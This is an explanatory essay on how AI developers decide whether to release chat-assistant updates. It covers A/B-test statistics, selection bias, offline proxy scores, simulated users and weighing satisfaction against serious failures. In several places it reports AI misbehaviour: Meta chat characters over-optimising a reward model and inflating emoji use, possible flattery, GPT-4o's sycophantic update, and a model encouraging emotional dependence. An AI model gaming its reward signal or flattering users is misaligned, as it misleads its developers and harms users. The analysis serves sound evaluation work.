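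Each A/B test also provides little information. A decision to release or reject a candidate carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If only one candidate in ten passes, the decision carries about half a bit on average. A preference label carries up to 0.19 bits about which response most people prefer if annotators match the majority three times in four, so 5,000 labels carry up to about 940 bits. An A/B test measures what users do, which labels can't, but its result covers the whole assistant and doesn't show which replies caused it. Teams therefore use labels to shape a model and live tests mainly to accept or reject it.

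Selection improves only the qualities a team measures and any others positively correlated with them. Suppose a team measures satisfaction perfectly in 20 candidates but doesn't measure accuracy. The candidate with the highest satisfaction will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on that measure. If accuracy is unrelated to satisfaction, accuracy won't change on average. If the correlation is −0.3, accuracy will fall by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the next round of selection may lower it again. A negative correlation is plausible, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer raised their error rates.

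Meta's chat characters improved most clearly on what the team was trying to improve. Nie and colleagues had annotators mark and rewrite replies that broke a character's instructions, and the share of such replies fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a set of hard mathematics problems, which the team monitored but did not try to improve, version 7 scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the project, which the researchers took as a sign that the characters had become more supportive. Some of the increase could have been flattery, which none of the 11 custom metrics they list measures.

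### The best of 20 equal candidates

Suppose the team tests 20 candidates that are all as good as the current version, and measures user satisfaction with each to a standard error of 1 percentage point. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the centre, so the winner will look about 1.9 points better than it is, by chance. With 100 candidates, the winner would look 2.5 points better.

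These figures assume that each candidate has its own control group. If all 20 share one control of the same size as each arm, the winner's expected advantage falls to about 1.3 points, because an error in the control raises or lowers every candidate's measured advantage equally.

A team can avoid this bias by testing the winner again on new users and reporting only the second result. The second test is no more precise than the first, but its errors didn't affect which candidate the team chose, so its result is as likely to understate the improvement as to overstate it. Averaging the two results would leave half of the first result's bias.

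Selection is still useful when the candidates' true effects differ. Suppose those effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The winner of the first round will appear to beat the average candidate by about 2.1 points, but only about 0.4 points of that lead is real. Picking the winner is better than picking at random, although the truly best candidate would have been about 0.9 points above average.

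Confirming such a small gain takes much more data than finding it. A standard error of 1 point requires about 3,200 independent conversations per arm. If the average candidate is no better than the current version, an 80% chance of detecting the winner's 0.4-point gain requires about 145,000 per arm. The confirmation therefore needs more than twice as many conversations as the whole first round. It makes sense to compare many candidates roughly, then use most of the traffic to test the one or two that do best.

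The same bias can build up over a series of releases. Nie and colleagues report eight changes in engagement breadth after the public launch, which multiply to a gain of about 21%. If the team chose those versions partly because they did well in the same tests, the true total is smaller. The researchers' chart of cumulative engagement also rises, but they say model updates don't account for all of the growth. Keeping a group of users on the first version throughout would have let the team measure the total gain directly.

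### Version 12 and the 65% limit

A fresh test corrects for luck but not for a faulty measure. If the team picks the candidate that its reward model scores highest and then tests it on new prompts with the same model, the candidate will probably win again.

Something like this seems to have happened with version 12 of Meta's chat characters, the main disappointment in a series of releases that mostly raised engagement. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, although version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% under the reward model trained on user traffic. Successful versions had typically scored between 50% and 65%. Under a second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

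To avoid over-optimising again, Nie and colleagues now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% over the previous version, with 65% as the limit. They also treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. Elsewhere in the paper they describe keeping win rates below 70%, so the 65% limit should be read as approximate.

The limit is based on one failure, version 12. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and did well, but versions 9 to 11 had also done well before it existed, so the later results don't show that the limit helped. The interval for version 12's fall in depth only just excludes zero. The stronger evidence is that the reward model predicted a larger improvement for version 12 than for any other version, but users showed none.

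The team still has a good reason to move in small steps. A reward model is most reliable on replies like those in its training data, and the team can collect new comparisons after each release. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if three successive versions each beat the previous one 60% of the time, the third would beat the starting version 77% of the time. That is a larger change than the team attempted with version 12, but the team would have retrained its reward model twice before reaching it.

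A cap on the win rate limits the damage from a flawed score but doesn't identify the flaw. In one experiment, the Meta team removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward their use. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, and now cleans up those turns as well as checking the reward model.

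### Checking an offline score against live tests

Comparing an offline score's predictions with the results of many A/B tests is a more direct way to find out whether the score is useful. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (September 2026) does this for 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control from 27 experiments on Meta's assistant.

To compute the score, the candidate and the control each write the next reply in 4,832 stored conversations, all cut off after a user's message. For each reply, a classifier trained on past conversations estimates the chance that the user would return for a new session within six hours. The raw score is the difference between the two versions' average estimates.

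The researchers then calibrated this score by using past experiments to learn how it related to changes in engagement over seven days. The calibrated score is a weighted sum of four quantities known before a test begins, including the raw score and whether the candidate belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier (a rough grouping of models by ability).

Each score has an interval that reflects how much it varies with the choice of stored conversations. The score predicts a rise in engagement if the whole interval is above zero and a fall if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise, there is no prediction. A prediction is correct if the live test later shows a significant change in the same direction.

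The researchers summarise the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of calls that were correct) and recall (the share of significant live results that the score correctly predicted):

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant live results)

The main test covers 113 comparisons from eight experiments that began after the researchers had finalized the formula. The calibrated score predicted 75 changes, 58 of them correctly, and the live tests found 68 significant changes. This gives an F1 of 116/143, or 81.1%, with no predictions in the wrong direction. The raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

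Splitting the comparisons by tier changes the picture:

| Comparisons | Score | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| | Calibrated | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between different tiers | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| | Calibrated | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within one tier | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| | Calibrated | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

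All 31 errors of direction came from comparisons between tiers, and most of the correction came from including the tier in the calibrated score. This is clearer in an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, 22 of which were between tiers. In all 22, the raw score predicted a rise in engagement but the live test found a fall. The calibrated score got all 22 right. It still did when the researchers removed the classifier, but it got them all wrong when they removed the tier instead. The classifier did add useful information in an older set of experiments.

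Within a tier, calibration raised F1 by only 3.7 points. When the researchers repeatedly resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so they don't claim to have shown an improvement.

The team's warmer candidate is about as capable as the current version, so the within-tier results are the relevant ones. Over the two batches, the calibrated score produced 54 within-tier calls, and the live tests confirmed 25 (46%). Some of the rest may have been real changes too small for the live test to detect. It is encouraging that no live test significantly contradicted a call, but only those 25 calls coincided with a significant live result. Even if they were independent, the true rate of wrong-direction calls could be as high as 11%.

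The calibrated score still did better than five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of model judges and rule-based checks. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, its F1 score was 72.4%, while theirs ranged from 0% to 46.7%. Many of the offline numbers that a team consults may therefore be poor predictors of how users will behave, and the team can only find out by comparing them with past tests.

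The researchers made every prediction before its experiment began, so they could not have fitted the formula to the results. But they chose how to analyse the data, including the split by tier, after seeing the outcomes.

The audit also measures agreement with engagement, and engagement may not be what a developer should maximise. The Meta researchers say the score should help decide which candidates get a live test but should never be a criterion for launch. Even under that rule, a candidate that helps screen-reader users and changes nothing for everyone else would score near zero and might never get a test. The researchers recommend that people review the lowest-ranked candidates instead of rejecting them automatically.

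### Following fewer conversations for longer

The Meta researchers also looked at how to spend a fixed budget of classifier scores, using 130 comparisons from six experiments. With 1,000 scores, a team can judge one reply in each of 1,000 conversations. Or it can take 250 conversations, have a language model play the user for three more turns, and judge all four replies in each. The first approach reached an F1 of 68.2% and the second 79.8%. The second even beat scoring one reply in each of 5,000 conversations, which reached 77.6%. (These figures use a more lenient form of F1 than the main test.)

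A likely reason is that some failures appear only after the first reply, such as when the user asks for clarification or tries to correct a mistake. Very long continuations did worse, perhaps because the simulated user gradually behaved less like a real one. With 1,000 conversations, F1 peaked at 81.9% after three extra turns and fell to 76.2% after eight.

The choice of conversations also mattered. A language model searched each stored conversation for the point where a strong and a weak assistant would be most likely to differ. Choosing 100 conversations this way gave an F1 of 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for 100 random ones, though the advantage shrank as the set grew.

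The result for extra turns may itself reflect selection error, because the researchers picked the best setting for each budget on the same data they used to measure it. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, the gain from three extra turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. The team should still test whole conversations to look for gradual effects of warmth, but it shouldn't assume that these tests will predict its A/B results better.

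### Simulated users as substitutes

If a language model can play the user for three turns, a team might also use it to replace all the users in an A/B test. The team would give the model profiles of real users, show it the current version or the candidate, and record the satisfaction rating it gives. The team could run thousands of these tests a day without exposing anyone to a bad assistant.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify (2026), sets out what must be true for this to work. It treats a simulated response as a surrogate for a human one, much as seven-day return can be for six-month return. Simulated users don't have to respond exactly as people do. Suppose past tests show that simulated satisfaction moves by 10 points whenever real satisfaction moves by 4. If the warmer candidate raises simulated satisfaction by 5 points,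 the team can predict a real gain of 2.

This correction depends on two assumptions. First, the simulated response must capture everything about the change that affects people's real responses, so that among users with the same profile and simulated response, knowing which version each user got doesn't help predict their real responses. Second, the relationship between simulated and real responses must be the same in the new test as in the old ones.

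Warmth could easily violate the first assumption. The panicking speaker may calm down after a kind reply, sleep better and give a better talk, and so be more satisfied the next day. A simulated user doesn't give the talk, so it can only predict what such a person would report.

Random variation in the model's answers also makes a simple calibration underestimate the true effect. If the noise in a single simulated response has the same variance as the real differences between responses, the calibration will recover only half of the effect. Averaging ten responses for each user raises this to 91% and takes little compute.

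Persson and colleagues tested the method on old experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these tests, only one of the two headlines was a question. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the answers. The predicted effect was in the right direction but only 39% as large as the real one.

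They then calibrated the predictions with human clicks from a larger set of 3,603 tests. A simple linear correction still fell significantly short of the human effect. Two more flexible methods gave effects of 0.079 and 0.072 points, and the remaining gaps could be due to chance. But those estimates are only 68% and 62% of the human effect, so the experiment can't show whether the methods recovered all of it or missed about a third. The experiment also measured a single click on a headline, a much simpler response than satisfaction with a conversation about someone's marriage.

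The team can check the assumptions on past changes, but they may still fail for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues conclude that a test on simulated users is "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to defend for novel changes, where such tests would save the most. Long-term effects are harder still to predict, because the team would have to predict short-term behaviour from simulated responses, and then use that prediction to estimate what happens months later.

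A small test on real users therefore remains worthwhile, and the researchers suggest choosing its size by weighing the harm to its participants against the harm of a wrong release. For a product this large, this clearly favours testing. Suppose a bad candidate does the same amount of harm per week to each person who gets it. Giving it to 1% of users for a week does a hundredth as much harm as giving it to everyone for a week. If a mistaken release would last ten weeks, the test prevents as much harm as it causes if it lowers the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. Simulated users are better suited to discarding weak ideas early and to situations too dangerous for testing on real people.

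### When good results aren't enough

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when the evidence is mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to its A/B test than to its testers' doubts and released an update to GPT-4o, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI then announced that its safety review would treat issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before every launch, and testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision. OpenAI also planned to let some users opt in to early versions and give direct feedback. These volunteers can describe problems that no metric tracks, though they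 are not a random sample.

A published rule doesn't show how a company applies it. Good evidence would be OpenAI holding back a candidate because of its personality even though users liked it in an A/B test, but outsiders rarely see rejected candidates. The rule also doesn't help if tests before release miss the problem. For example, OpenAI's replay of past conversations didn't detect GPT-5.4's greater tendency to encourage emotional dependence.

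Abandoning every candidate that testers object to would be wasteful. Suppose they object to 80% of harmful candidates and 30% of harmless ones, and one candidate in 20 is harmful. Only about 12% of their objections would concern a harmful candidate. It would still be reasonable to pause a release until the team has tested the specific complaint. In April 2025, OpenAI could have spent a week measuring how often the new GPT-4o agreed with false or reckless statements, and the delay would have done the company very little harm.

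### Weighing satisfaction against serious failures

The team with 10 million conversations a day has a clearer problem than a vague sense that something is off. Suppose its tests find the half-point rise in satisfaction it hoped for, and also find that serious failures have doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations. Releasing the warmer candidate would produce 50,000 more satisfied conversations and 1,000 more serious failures a day. If one failure counts as much as w satisfied conversations, the net benefit is

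50,000 − 1,000w

This is zero when w is 50, so the candidate is worth releasing only if a serious failure, such as encouraging someone in a manic episode to stop taking their medication, matters less than 50 people getting what they came for.

Some of those people only wanted a recipe, so 50 seems far too low. But not every dangerous reply leads to harm. If one in 100 does, the break-even point is one serious injury or death for every 5,000 satisfied conversations. At that rate, the candidate would cause ten such injuries or deaths a day. Most people would still refuse the trade.

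Both numbers are uncertain. With the smallest A/B test that could reliably detect a half-point gain, the 95% interval runs from about 15,000 to 85,000 extra satisfied conversations a day. With 235,000 perfectly graded conversations per arm, the interval for extra failures runs from about 300 to 1,700. The extremes of the two intervals give a break-even weight anywhere from 9 to about 280. If the team thinks a serious failure matters more than 280 satisfied conversations, it can reject the candidate without settling on a weight or collecting more data.

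With a weighted score like this, a team has to state its values and treat every candidate the same way. But many small benefits can outweigh a few catastrophes, and a team that wants to release something can adjust the weights after seeing the results. The team should at least fix the weights beforehand.

The alternative is a veto, where the team sets a limit on serious failures and rejects any candidate that exceeds it, however much the candidate improves satisfaction. This removes the temptation to accept more failures in exchange for higher satisfaction, but checking a strict limit takes a lot of data. Even if the candidate is no worse than the current version, the team needs about 157,000 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the failure rate, and about 16 million per arm for the same chance of ruling out a 10% rise.

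Each additional veto also makes it more likely that a harmless candidate will be rejected. If such a candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. And if every limit is relative to the current version, small permitted increases can accumulate. Ten releases that each raise the failure rate by 10% would multiply it by 2.6, so the team also needs a fixed ceiling.

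A separate veto on each kind of serious failure can do harm. Suppose another candidate prevented 400 of the current 1,000 serious failures a day but caused 20 of a new kind that is equally bad. A strict veto on the new kind would reject the candidate, and 380 more people a day would get a dangerous reply than if the team had released it. A more sensible approach is to weigh serious failures against each other and apply the veto to their weighted total. The team can use an ordinary weighted score for everything less serious, such as tone, length and speed.

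The warmer candidate fails under that rule. Its doubled failure rate would also be grounds for blocking it under OpenAI's rules, whatever the A/B test found. But if nearly all the extra failures occur when someone is in crisis, the team could still use the warmer version for other conversations and keep the current one for crises. With a filter that recognises 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, the extra failures would fall from 1,000 to 100 a day, while the gain in satisfied conversations would fall only from 50,000 to about 49,500. The break-even weight would rise from 50 to 495.

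A hundred extra dangerous replies a day may still be too many, in which case the team has to retrain the candidate. The combination could also cause a problem that neither version has alone. Someone who mentions suicide after talking to a warm assistant for half an hour would find the assistant suddenly cooler. The team would have to test the combined system as a new candidate, using complete conversations that include the switch.
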